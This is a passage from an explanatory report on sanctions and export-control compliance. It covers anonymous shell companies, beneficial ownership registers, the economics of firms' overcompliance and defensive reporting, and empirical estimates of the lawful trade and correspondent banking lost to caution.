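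Lawyers disagree about what applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues despite the suspension. BIS's own text suggests otherwise, because it suspends all the changes that the Affiliates Rule made, including those to Part 732 of the regulations, and Red Flag 29 is one of those changes. The older red flags remain, so an exporter who learns that a listed company partly owns a customer would still be unwise to ignore this.

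The uncertainty makes it hard for firms to decide how much to spend on preparing. The National Law Review expects the rule to remain a negotiating tool, so it could be suspended again or return at short notice. It still advises companies to trace their customers' owners now and to add ownership clauses to their contracts. A large chip maker can do this as a precaution, but a small distributor might reasonably wait to see whether the rule returns, and would then have very little time to prepare.

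### How easy it is to form a company without saying who you are

These ownership calculations are possible only if somebody knows who holds the shares. The first firm able to ask is often a company service provider, a business that registers companies for clients. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says that providers should obtain certified proof of a client's identity and be able to name the company's true owner.

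Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers do this in a field experiment, described in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* and their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. They posed as 21 fictitious customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 providers in 180 countries, asking each to set up an anonymous company. They randomly varied what the emails said. In the baseline version, the customer came from "Norstralia", an invented stand-in for a small, rich country with little corruption. In other versions, the customer worked in government procurement in a corrupt country or had a profile that suggested a link to terrorist financing. Other emails mentioned the FATF's rules or legal penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

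In 48 percent of the replies, the provider did not demand proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. Many providers never answered, so the shares of all providers approached are lower. Of the 1,118 baseline emails to providers outside the United States, 502 got no answer. Another 124 providers refused, 211 demanded proper documents, 184 asked for something less and 97 asked for nothing. The last two groups, 281 providers in total, were willing to act without proper identification. They made up 46 percent of the providers that replied but only 25 percent of those approached.

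Even the lower figure offers little protection, because a person who wants to hide needs only one willing provider. At those rates, it would take about four emails on average to find a provider that did not insist on proper documents, and about a dozen to find one that wanted none. Kraakman identified this weakness in gatekeepers whose clients can go to a rival.

Providers reacted to the customer who looked like a terrorist financier mostly by not replying. Outside the United States, 58 percent of those approached did not answer, compared with 45 percent in the baseline group. The share willing to act without proper identification fell from 25 to 16 percent. But among providers that did offer a company, 52 percent still asked for too little identification, compared with 57 percent in the baseline group. A provider that doesn't reply keeps itself out of trouble, but it doesn't warn anyone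 else about the customer. Reminding providers of the FATF's rules had no significant effect on compliance.

Providers in rich countries did worst. Only nine of the 1,722 American providers surveyed asked for proper identification, although providers in tax havens did much better than those in other rich countries. Because poor countries did better, Findley and colleagues infer that compliance is affordable and that rich countries are unwilling to insist on it. That seems fair for a certified copy of a passport, but tracing owners through several jurisdictions could still be expensive.

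The experiment recorded what providers asked for by email, and some might have demanded more before completing the paperwork. It is also more than a decade old, and many governments have changed their rules since. Still, it shows why a supplier should not rely much on a certificate of incorporation. Larch's certificate could be genuine even if the provider that arranged it never learned who was paying.

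### What ownership registers add

Governments have tried to fill this gap with registers of beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control companies. The FATF's Recommendation 24, which it tightened in 2022, calls on countries to ensure that their authorities can quickly obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about these owners, through a register or an equally efficient alternative. It does not require countries to give the public or a foreign server distributor access to that information.

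Even a complete and open register would not reliably show whether the 50 percent rules cover a company. Registers usually record people with more than about 25 percent of a company. If two people on the SDN List held 30 and 20 percent, the register might show only the larger stake, and a bank that relied on it would wrongly conclude that the company was not blocked. Beneficial ownership registers also name people, while many of the parties on the Entity List are companies. If a company on the list has thousands of shareholders, none of them may hold enough to count as a beneficial owner of its subsidiary, and registers commonly record a senior manager instead. A supplier checking the subsidiary would then see an unfamiliar name and no mention of the parent. Ordinary shareholder records, where a country publishes them, are more useful for adding up stakes, but they cover only that country's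 companies.

The United States has largely stopped collecting ownership information from its own companies. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, for a database that was never public. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but no longer had to name their American owners. The exemption matters for export control because the Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies. A firm on the Entity List could own an American company that the rule does not restrict and that does not have to tell FinCEN who owns it. That company would still have to obtain any licence required to export chips, but its supplier could easily mistake it for an ordinary domestic customer.

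EU law used to require member states to let any member of the public see who owned a company. The EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down in November 2022, finding that it interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection more than was strictly necessary. Several countries closed their registers to the public soon afterwards. A 2024 directive gives a right of access to people with a legitimate interest, and member states had until July 2026 to apply those provisions. These people include journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, and people about to do business with a company who want to avoid a link to money laundering or terrorist financing. Banks have access for their own customer checks. An exporter might qualify as a prospective business partner, though complying with American export rules is not the purpose stated in the directive.

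The court's worry was reasonable. Fraudsters and kidnappers, as well as investigators, can use a public register to find out who owns a profitable family firm, and nearly all the people listed have done nothing wrong. For enforcing a blacklist, public access also seems less important than access for the firms that have to make the checks. But those firms need data in bulk, because a bank with a million customers cannot file a million requests and explain its interest in each. Closing a register to the public also shuts out some of the people most likely to notice false entries, which matters a lot if the registrar does not check what companies file.

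For many years Britain's Companies House accepted most filings without checking them, so its public register was not very reliable. A 2023 law gave it powers to question and reject information, and since November 2025 it has been phasing in compulsory identity checks for directors and people with significant control. Those checks should get rid of invented names, but verifying that the named person really owns the shares is much harder. If Larch's only registered shareholder were a cousin of a manager at the Chinese company, holding the shares under a private agreement, the cousin could pass an identity check with a genuine passport.

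## Why do firms refuse more business than the law forbids?

A distributor that cannot find out who owns Larch Compute can sell its servers to someone else, and no export agency will fine it for turning Larch away. If it sells to Larch and the owner turns out to be a blacklisted company, the fine may be far larger than the profit on the order. Much overcompliance comes from this imbalance. Some firms also refuse lawful business because they have misread the rules, because a lender insists, or because they want nothing to do with a country that has started a war.

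Verdier compares real firms with a hypothetical firm that takes every profitable deal the law allows and no others. A real firm would have to know exactly what the law forbids to do the same.

The old embargoes banned nearly all trade with a country, so the limits were usually clear. The sanctions lawyers Smith and Poplin write that the United States moved in the 1990s, and faster after September 2001, towards lists of named parties and partial bans. Banks and companies then had to interpret American foreign policy as well as carry it out. The government may want some trade with a sanctioned country to continue, in food for example, but a company has no reason to take part unless the trade is profitable.

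### What a customer has to earn

Once the cost of checking is included, Verdier's economic account implies that a firm refuses a customer if the expected profit is less than that cost plus the chance of a penalty multiplied by the penalty's size.

Suppose a bank would earn $2,000 a year from a small electronics trader. A proper check costs $1,500 in staff time, and afterwards there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance that the account will lead to a $10 million penalty. That risk costs the bank $1,000 on average. The account would therefore bring in $2,000 and cost $2,500, so the bank turns the trader away even though he is almost certainly honest.

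Suppose a chip seller would make $1 billion from one very large buyer, with a 5 percent chance of a $1 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $50 million, and a $5 million investigation would still leave most of the profit. The seller therefore accepts the buyer, even though it is 500 times as likely as the small trader to bring a penalty.

| Customer | Profit | Cost of checking | Average cost of penalty | Result | Decision |
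|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trader | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 | −$500 | Refuse |
| Small trader, cheaper check | $2,000 | $500 | $1,000 | +$500 | Accept |
| Small trader, $4 million penalty | $2,000 | $1,500 | $400 | +$100 | Accept |
| Very large buyer | $1 billion | $5 million | $50 million | +$945 million | Accept |

The same rule therefore predicts overcompliance with small customers and undercompliance with large ones. Undercompliance is worse than the table suggests, because the authorities miss many violations. If they penalise one in ten, a 5 percent chance of a penalty implies a 50 percent chance that the buyer is a front. The law does not allow a seller to treat those odds as a business risk, since BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. But a seller that expects to make $945 million has a strong motive to decide that the evidence is unclear.

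Small suppliers are at a disadvantage too. Kohl, in *Unilateral and Extraterritorial Sanctions Symposium*, treats compliance as a fixed cost of entering a foreign market. A $1 million annual programme is a minor expense for a company that earns $50 million in a region, but it would exceed the earnings of one that makes $500,000 there. Kohl therefore expects sanctions to push smaller and less productive firms out of international trade and leave more of it to the largest.

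The rule works less well when the penalty could destroy the firm. Smith and Poplin cite ABLV, a Latvian bank that collapsed within days of the US Treasury naming it a money-laundering concern. A bank that fears losing its access to dollars may refuse even a very profitable customer, because no single account is worth risking the whole bank. Fines that a company can survive do not have this effect.

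### Unclear rules and plain mistakes

Firms can seldom estimate the chance of a penalty, because they often can't tell whether a deal is legal. Verdier gives the example of an American equipment maker that owns a Russian joint venture with a local partner who is not under sanctions. As a Russian company, the venture may sell to Russian customers on the SDN List, but its American chief executive may not take part in those sales. She could leave them to a colleague, but OFAC might not believe that she has no role in her company's contracts. Several American companies in Russia have left, some by selling their share to a competitor from a third country.

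The meaning of a ban can stay unclear for months. President Biden banned "new investment" in Russia's energy sector in March 2022 and in the whole economy in April, but according to Smith and Poplin, OFAC did not explain what the phrase meant until 6 June. Until then, a company with a factory in Russia had to guess whether replacing a worn-out machine counted. Many firms also expected the rules to tighten, so it made sense for them to leave before they had to.

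When firms cannot easily estimate the risk of a particular deal, they rely on rough signs such as the customer's nationality. OFAC's procedures encourage firms to leave a wide margin of safety, because OFAC considers the quality of a firm's compliance programme when deciding how to treat a violation, but no standard programme design guarantees leniency.

Other refusals may not be calculated. Gordon (2025), in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*, describes an American payments company whose terms of service list 30 "sanctioned" countries and regions, and another whose terms exclude 42. Only seven of those places were under comprehensive sanctions that would forbid the service. Both companies excluded Ethiopia, a country of 120 million people, where OFAC's list named three individuals and two organisations. Gordon thinks companies usually write such clauses because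 they confuse a list of names with an embargo, though these two may also have decided that dozens of small markets didn't justify the legal work.

Enforcement over harmless goods makes it easier for firms to decide to refuse business. In 2016 PanAmerican Seed paid OFAC $4.32 million for exporting flower seeds to Iranian distributors. OFAC acknowledged that the exports would probably have qualified for a licence, but the company had not applied for one. A small exporter that reads about the case may decide to get advice before selling seeds to Iran, or may just as easily decide not to sell there at all.

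### Lenders, insurers and public opinion

Even when a firm is confident that a sale is legal, its lenders or insurers may keep it from going ahead. Gordon explains that loan agreements often forbid the borrower to use the money for any business involving a sanctions target, even if the law allows it, and that most borrowers must accept the clause to get the loan. Borrowers then risk losing their financing as well as being fined, so they become more cautious than the law requires. Insurers can have a similar effect. Smith and Poplin mention that after firms rushed to leave Russia in 2022, nobody would insure some grain shipments.

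Banks put pressure on one another too. In an example from Gordon, a bank considers taking on a charity that works in Afghanistan. Investigating the charity may take weeks or months, and once payments begin, the larger banks that pass them on may ask questions and start to regard the smaller bank as risky. A compliance officer who recommends the charity gains little if all goes well and may be blamed if something goes wrong, so refusal may be the officer's best choice even when the account would be profitable for the bank.

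Reputation can matter more than any of this. In November 2020 the United States banned Americans from trading the public securities of certain "Communist Chinese military companies", including the consumer electronics maker Xiaomi. Some firms also ended business with the named companies that the ban did not cover, partly because they feared the association. The Biden administration later removed Xiaomi from the list. Politicians can also object to business that officials want to continue. In September 2022 members of Congress berated executives of JP Morgan and Citibank for serving Russian oil and gas companies, although sanctions permitted those transactions and the Treasury had been lobbying the banks to keep processing them.

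Some companies leave because they disapprove. McDonald's said that owning restaurants in Russia was no longer consistent with its values, and Verdier cites a count of more than 1,200 companies that left after the invasion. Conviction is hard to separate from fear of customers or of the next round of sanctions, because a company may have all of these motives and will usually announce the most flattering one. The motive matters because a clearer rule might persuade the equipment maker to keep its joint venture but would not bring back a company that left in protest.

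### What BNP Paribas changed

The case against BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, raised banks' estimate of the possible penalty more than any other. In June 2014, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* that the bank would pay $8.9736 billion for moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system on behalf of sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. HSBC's 2012 penalty of about $1.9 billion was less than a quarter of that.

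BNP Paribas served these clients knowingly, not because its screening had failed. In August 2005 a senior compliance officer warned colleagues that nine Arab banks were using their accounts at the bank only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, and that this circumvented the US embargo, but the business continued. In 2006, after some Cuban payments were blocked in the United States, the bank removed the Cuban names and resent the money as a lump sum. It admitted continuing its Cuban business to preserve its client relationships. Transactions tied to Iran continued into 2012, nearly two years after the bank had opened an internal investigation and promised to cooperate with the government.

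This is the kind of undercompliance that the refusal rule predicts for valued clients. If we assume a profit margin of 1 percent for illustration, since the bank's actual profit isn't given here, it would have earned $88 million on these payments. With a penalty of almost $9 billion, the business would then have made sense only if the chance of paying it was below about 1 percent. The US attorney in Manhattan said that the bank had counted on never being held to account. After 2014 other banks could no longer assume that a penalty would bear some relation to their profits. New York's financial regulator also made BNP Paribas part with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer, and suspended dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved.

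Smith and Poplin believe that this and similar cases had a profound effect, and they quote other researchers as saying that American and European banks now almost universally try to meet their sanctions obligations. The Manhattan district attorney claimed in the BNP Paribas announcement that his office's seven cases since 2009 had fundamentally changed how all banks do business. These are the opinions of well-placed people, some of whom have an interest in the answer. The effect of a single huge fine is also hard to measure, because every large bank heard about it at the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

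Banks' response to the easing of sanctions on Iran is better evidence. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the United States lifted many of its sanctions on foreign companies that traded with Iran, and in May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry urged European banks to resume business there, but few did. HSBC, Standard Chartered and Deutsche Bank all cited their earlier settlements with US authorities. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, wrote that Washington offered no assurance about how its regulators and prosecutors would later treat the business. Past penalties clearly affected these decisions, but perhaps not only through fear. Gordon notes that some settlements forbade banks to take on new high-risk business, so those banks could not have returned to Iran.

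### When reports stop informing

Penalties can also make banks' reports to the authorities less informative. Banks must report transactions they suspect of money laundering, and they risk a fine if they fail to report one that turns out to be criminal. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the effect of very high fines. The published version (Takáts, 2011) finds that banks then file more reports but give the authorities less information.

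In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may or may not be money laundering. By paying for monitoring, it gets a signal, high or low, which is correct with probability δ. If α is the share of all transfers that are laundering, the chance that a particular transfer is laundering is:

- after a high signal, αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]
- after a low signal, α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

The bank then decides whether to file a report, which is too short to convey everything it knows. The government sees only whether there is a report and chooses how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

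Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 transfers are laundering and that the signal is correct 90 percent of the time. The signal will be high for 10,800 transfers, of which 900, or one in 12, are laundering. Of the 89,200 low-signal transfers, 100 are laundering, or one in 892. Suppose also that a report costs the bank $100 to prepare and that the government uncovers one in ten unreported laundering transfers. If the bank does not report a high-signal transfer, it loses 1/120 of the fine on average. For a low-signal transfer, the average loss is 1/8,920 of the fine.

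If the fine is between $12,000 and $892,000, the bank minimizes its costs by reporting only the high-signal transfers. If the fine is larger, it minimizes them by reporting every transfer. The government then receives 100,000 reports, 1 percent of which concern laundering, and cannot tell from them which transfers to investigate.

Takáts proposes lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report. With a $400 fee, a report in this example would cost the bank $500, and the bank would report selectively at any fine between $60,000 and about $4.5 million. Surprisingly, the model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government has reason to investigate serious harm more thoroughly, so it is more likely to catch a bank that failed to report. Unless it also lowers the fine, banks will start reporting everything.

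American experience up to 2006 was consistent with this. Fines and reports both increased, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while money-laundering prosecutions fell and estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Regulators complained of "defensive filing", and one bank reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. But prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reports.

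Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found a more encouraging result in Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* uses confidential supervisory data to compare changes in reporting at inspected and uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's argument, which concerns excessive fines. An inspection may lead a bank to monitor its customers better, whereas a higher fine may only make it more afraid of not reporting. The Italian result suggests that supervisors can change what banks do without making their reports useless.

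Refusals can leave the authorities with even less information than excessive reporting does. A bank that closes the accounts of 500 electronics traders may have got rid of one smuggler, but it has not identified the smuggler, so it has nothing useful to tell the government.

### Prudence, and whether the government gains from it

Some refusals that look excessive were reasonable when they were made. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, the group was already under US sanctions, and OFAC had never defined who belonged to it. OFAC's ownership rule could also plausibly have extended the sanctions to the whole Afghan state, so a bank that stopped payments that month was being prudent. By February 2022 OFAC had expressly authorised a broad range of transactions involving Afghanistan's governing institutions. A bank that still refused them had a weaker excuse, though it could fairly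 say that the checks cost more than the payments earned.

The banks that stayed out of Iran in 2016 look wise in retrospect, because the United States left the nuclear agreement two years later and restored the sanctions. A bank that had built up Iranian business by then would have had to abandon it.

Smith and Poplin prefer to reserve "overcompliance" for refusals made without looking at the individual case. This definition usefully excludes a bank that investigates a customer and decides that it cannot manage the risk. But under the refusal rule, the cost of looking at the individual case often makes a small customer unprofitable. The bank that turned away the electronics trader would be overcomplying even by this narrower definition, although it would have lost money by doing otherwise.

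Verdier is not sure that governments dislike overcompliance, even though it blurs the distinctions they drew. Precise rules can show evaders how to stay just outside them, and those evaders may have a state's resources. Companies with a valuable deal at stake can pay for advice or ask OFAC, so the trade lost to vagueness may be mostly trade that policymakers do not much value. Verdier also suggests that rules are vague partly because lawyers and consultants earn more from them. He does see a problem in harm to innocent third parties, which neither officials nor companies have enough reason to consider.

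Smith and Poplin object that sanctions are a bargaining tool, and that a government cannot bargain with pressure it does not control. If companies leave at the first announcement, as they did in Russia in 2022, the government has less to threaten. If they stay away after it lifts the sanctions, it cannot deliver the reward it promised, as Iran complained after 2016. Overcompliance can even help the targeted government. Technology companies kept denying Iranians communications services that US rules had come to allow, and many people turned to pirated software that could give the Iranian authorities access to their accounts.

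The Treasury's conduct supports Smith and Poplin on Russia, because its officials were still visiting banks in January 2023 to encourage permitted business. Verdier's argument is stronger when a government mainly wants to weaken an opponent and does not expect to lift the sanctions soon. Such a government loses little from extra pressure that it did not have to legislate, at least if the people who suffer are not its own voters or allies.

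Neither argument fits a blacklist of technology buyers very well. Verdier distinguishes economic sanctions, which are meant to hurt many people connected with a hostile state, from money-laundering controls, where turning away an innocent customer achieves nothing. The Entity List is closer to money-laundering controls in this respect. If Larch is honest, a distributor that refuses to sell to it puts no pressure on any listed company in China. The refusal could still help if the servers might later have been resold to such a company, but the benefit depends on how likely resale was, and the distributor has not tried to find that out.

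## How much lawful trade and banking is lost?

Nobody keeps a record of the lawful deals that firms turn down. If Larch Compute is honest and a distributor refuses it anyway, the distributor files no report, and the lost sale appears in trade statistics only as slightly lower exports to the region. Researchers have to infer refusals from such falls, but exports fall for many reasons other than caution. The buyers' country may be in recession, its government may have banned the goods in retaliation, or customers may be angry with the seller's government. The bank that handled the payments may also have withdrawn out of caution, even though the exporter was willing to sell.

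Most studies of this question use a comparison that economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose that sales to China fall from $100 million to $70 million among American suppliers with a newly blacklisted customer, and from $100 million to $90 million among similar suppliers without one. A recession or a tariff would presumably have hit both groups, so such causes account for about $10 million of the first group's drop, and the listing accounts for the other $20 million. This estimate is right only if sales in the two groups would otherwise have changed by about the same amount, so researchers check whether they did in earlier years.

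The $20 million still includes all the effects of the listing. Part of it is sales that the law now forbids. Part may be lawful sales that nervous suppliers gave up, and part may be orders that Chinese customers took elsewhere because they expected to be listed next. A researcher can separate these only with more information, such as which products the law banned or why a firm left.

### Fewer links between banks

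A bank that pays someone in a country where it has no office usually uses a correspondent bank, which holds an account for it and passes the money on. The most detailed counts of these relationships come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a committee of central bankers (CPMI 2023), and are based on traffic over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payment instructions.

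| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Change for US dollar payments |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% |
| Rest of Europe | −34% | −41% |
| Asia | −30% | −39% |
| Northern America | −19% | −19% |

The count behind these percentages includes a bank once for every corridor in which it is active, where a corridor is payments from one country to another (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020, *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*). A bank that stops serving ten small countries therefore shows up as ten losses, so the percentages do not measure how many banks closed or left the business altogether.

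The figures end in 2022, and a November 2025 Bank for International Settlements speech still used data from the same period. The trade publication Trade Treasury Payments reports that the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025, but gives no numbers.

Small island states did worst. Melanesia, which includes Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu, lost 63 percent of its correspondents and 76 percent of those that handled dollars. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* describes the region's remaining links as "unsustainably low".

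De-risking does not seem to explain the whole decline. Western Europe lost 31 percent of its correspondents, nearly as much as Africa, and few compliance officers would avoid Western Europe as a region. Some of the decline there must come from mergers, cost cutting or new ways of paying. The number of correspondents was also falling everywhere in 2012 and 2013, before the BNP Paribas penalty, although it fell faster in most regions between 2016 and 2018.

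When some correspondent banks withdraw, the remaining ones can often handle the payments, so the number of lost relationships is by itself a poor measure of how much lawful business disappeared. According to the credit-union association WOCCU, the number of correspondent relationships fell by 4 percent worldwide in 2020, while the volume of payments rose by 2 percent and their value by 7 percent. Albania lost 43 percent of its correspondents between 2011 and 2022, yet the number of payments more than doubled. In Afghanistan, which lost 66 percent, payments fell by 93 percent.

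### Exporters whose bank lost its correspondent

Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, asked banks that rely on foreign correspondent banks why they had lost those relationships. Of the 131 banks invited, 91 completed the survey. They were in 28 countries, mostly in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and North Africa. The most common answer, given by 37 percent, was that the business earned too little to justify the cost of additional customer checks. Another 32 percent said foreign banks had left because of stricter enforcement against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3 percent cited lower demand from their own customers. The respondents were describing other banks' motives, which they might not have known, but the most common answer is what the refusal rule predicts for a small customer. Banks that kept their access reported that it cost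 35 percent more in 2019 than in 2017.

Borchert and colleagues then measured what happened to exporters. They obtained the history of correspondent links for 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey, located the banks' branches, and matched these branches with exporters in the same towns. They counted a town as affected once any bank with a branch there had lost a correspondent. They paired each exporter in an affected town with an exporter in an unaffected town that was in the same country and industry and had similar exports, assets and productivity. The final sample covers 23,751 exporters in 706 towns and cities from 2011 to 2020.

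In the year a link disappeared, exporters in the town became 3.8 percentage points less likely to export, compared with exporters elsewhere. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue was 53 percent lower after two years, including firms that had stopped exporting. Firms sold more at home in later years, but not enough to make up for the lost export revenue. After four years they employed 11.8 percent fewer people.

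This design deals with the rival explanations fairly well. Any fall in German demand for Turkish textiles should have affected textile firms in both kinds of town. A local credit squeeze could look like a payments problem, so the study also controls for how much local banks were lending and how well capitalised they were. A further test uses each firm's main bank to compare exporters within the same town. In that test, the immediate fall in the chance of exporting was 5.1 points instead of 3.8, as expected if the lost link was the cause.

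A cautious reader might not rely too heavily on the four-year figure, because it is very large for a shock that can be as small as one local bank losing one link.

The damage was usually wider than that, because on average about 60 percent of the branches in an affected city lost a correspondent. Many of the firms were also small and would have struggled to find another route abroad. One of the two statistical methods shows slight differences between the groups before the links disappeared, which is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its exact size. Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report in the version forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies* that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some closed.

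The study is strong evidence that de-risking does innocent people a good deal of harm, because a furniture maker in Croatia has no say in how its local bank is rated by a bank in Frankfurt. But the study does not show that every withdrawal was excessive. Some local banks may have had poor controls, and a correspondent that dropped one for that reason was doing what regulators wanted.

### Russia in 2014: losses in goods that nobody had banned

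The sanctions that 37 countries imposed on Russia over Ukraine in 2014 were narrow by later standards. They froze the assets of named people and institutions, limited five large Russian financial institutions' access to Western funding, and restricted exports of arms, dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) and some specialised equipment. In August 2014 Russia responded by banning imports of many food and farm products from the sanctioning countries. Most other trade remained legal on both sides.

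*Friendly fire* (Crozet and Hinz, 2017) estimates how much lawful trade was lost, using monthly trade data from 2012 to 2015 for Russia, the sanctioning countries and 40 other large exporters. Its gravity model predicts trade between two countries from the size of each market and the obstacles to trade between them. Russia was buying less from everyone at the time because the oil price and the rouble had fallen. The model allows for this weaker demand, according to a VoxEU summary of the work, so it does not count the whole fall in Western sales as an effect of the conflict.

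Crozet and Hinz estimate that the sanctioning countries lost about $44 billion in exports by the end of 2015, only 9 percent of it in products under the Russian embargo. The other $40 billion or so was mostly in goods that remained legal to sell, because the data excluded arms, dual-use goods and controlled energy equipment. The version of the paper published in 2020 puts the total at $42 billion, or 0.3 percent of the sanctioning countries' exports.

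If a boycott by Russian shoppers had caused the fall in French exports, sales of recognisable French brands should have fallen more than those of anonymous industrial goods, but French customs records show little sign of this. Exports did fall more for products whose sellers rely heavily on trade finance, such as letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter once it receives the shipping documents.

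Crozet and Hinz have changed their explanation for these losses, which look like the result of cautious banks. In the 2016 version of their paper, they ruled out perceived country risk and attributed the losses to disrupted trade finance. In 2017 they combined the two explanations, arguing that legal uncertainty and weaker Russian banks had made trade harder to finance. By 2020 they attributed the losses mainly to country risk.

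A French bank that refuses every letter of credit from Russia, including lawful ones, is overcomplying. If a Russian bank cannot issue the letter because sanctions have cut off its funding, the sanctions are working as intended. An exporter who doubts that a Russian buyer will still be solvent in six months is making an ordinary business judgement. The $40 billion includes all three, in unknown proportions, so it does not measure overcompliance alone.

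Some researchers doubt that the Western measures had much effect on trade. Another VoxEU column on the same sanctions reports that the trade data mainly reflect Russia's ban on European farm products, and suggests that Western governments deliberately limited their own measures. The estimated loss in unbanned goods therefore depends partly on the model.

### Russia in 2022: firms that announced they were leaving

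A newer study, *Reducing trade with Russia* by De Lucio, Mínguez and colleagues (2026), comes closer to separating companies' decisions from what the law required, because many companies announced after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that they were leaving Russia. The researchers took the names of these companies from two public lists, one of them compiled at Yale, and matched them to Spanish customs records. They also identified which products EU sanctions covered, so they could distinguish trade in sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, both for firms that had announced a withdrawal and for firms that had not.

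Sanctions alone would have cut Spanish exports to Russia by an estimated 10 percent, and companies' voluntary withdrawals cut them by another 20 percent. Imports from Russia fell by an estimated 34 percent because of sanctions and 24 percent because of withdrawals. Companies that had announced their departure cut their exports of unsanctioned goods by 98 percent relative to those that had not. They stopped exporting 634 products that the sanctions did not cover, while the sanctions covered 896 of the products that Spain exported to Russia.

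ESCP (2026), a business school's policy paper, describes the cost of the EU's export bans to French exporters as concentrated and limited. This is compatible with the Spanish result, because the paper concerns the bans themselves and much of the Spanish loss came from companies that went further than the law required.

Even so, the 20 percent does not measure overcompliance as most people understand it, because some of the companies left in protest, not for fear of the law. De Lucio and colleagues do not separate reputational, ethical and economic motives, and they say that their estimate does not depend on which one applied. The figure could also be too low, because the comparison group would include small exporters that quietly stopped selling to Russia or whose banks refused to process payments from Moscow. The estimate also leaves out the effect of any such problems that affected all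 exporters.

The study found no significant fall in exports of dual-use goods as a result of the new sanctions, although these are among the goods that governments most want to keep from an army. This suggests that heavy losses of lawful trade can occur even when enforcement is weak where it matters most. But the sanctions may have had little effect on these exports because EU licensing rules already limited them before 2022.

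### Chinese customers who were not on a list

The evidence closest to AI chips comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. The researchers collected by hand the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on three Bureau of Industry and Security lists: the Entity List, the Military End-User List and the Unverified List, which names parties whose use of American goods officials have been unable to check.

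A commercial database of supply relationships linked 92 of the listed parties to American suppliers. Of those suppliers, 176 were supplying a listed party around the time it was listed. The study compared affected suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, and followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after.

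Suppliers dropped the listed customer, as the law intended. The number of relationships they ended with unlisted Chinese customers also rose by 50 to 75 percent compared with the other suppliers, and the number of new relationships with Chinese customers fell by 60 to 68 percent. Neither trend was visible before the listings.

These percentages describe changes in how many customer relationships end and begin, not the share of customers lost. If a supplier would normally lose four of its 100 unlisted Chinese customers in a year, an increase of 50 to 75 percent means it loses six or seven. The fall in new relationships may matter more in the long run, since a supplier that keeps losing customers at the usual rate and finds few new ones will eventually have little business in China.

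Crosignani and colleagues suggest, but did not measure, two reasons why suppliers also pulled back from unlisted customers. Suppliers may fear that these customers will pass the goods to a listed company, or the first listing may alert them to which companies the government might name next. Suppliers were right to drop a customer over an unresolved red flag, but doing so simply because the customer was Chinese was overcompliance.

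The database also does not record who ended a relationship. Listed Chinese companies responded by finding new suppliers at home, and unlisted ones may have done the same in case they were listed later. The database draws on company filings, press releases and news reports, so a supplier that stopped publicising its Chinese customers could look like one that had lost them. The 50 to 75 percent figure is good evidence that a listing's effects spread well beyond the listed party, but it is therefore an upper limit on what American suppliers' caution could explain within this sample.

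Over the following three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with a significant number of new ones in the United States or allied countries. Their share prices fell by an abnormal 2.5 percent around the announcements, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. This drop is the study's best-known result, but it is a poor measure of lost lawful trade because investors were also pricing in the loss of sales that had become illegal. *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), accepts that American companies lost sales because of the controls but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more.

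Some of the trade moved to other suppliers. Revenue rose at suppliers outside the United States that sold to the listed Chinese companies and were unaffected by the American controls. When a cautious American firm turns away a lawful customer, the customer may buy from someone else, so world trade may fall very little even though the American firm loses a sale.

### The engineers' association and Huawei

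Research links are harder to study than sales, because so many policies changed at once. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), a study of patent data, describes how the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in January 2018, passed new laws on export controls and foreign investment later that year, and put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. If Chinese and American engineers worked together less after that, any of these measures could be the cause, and from 2020 so could the pandemic.

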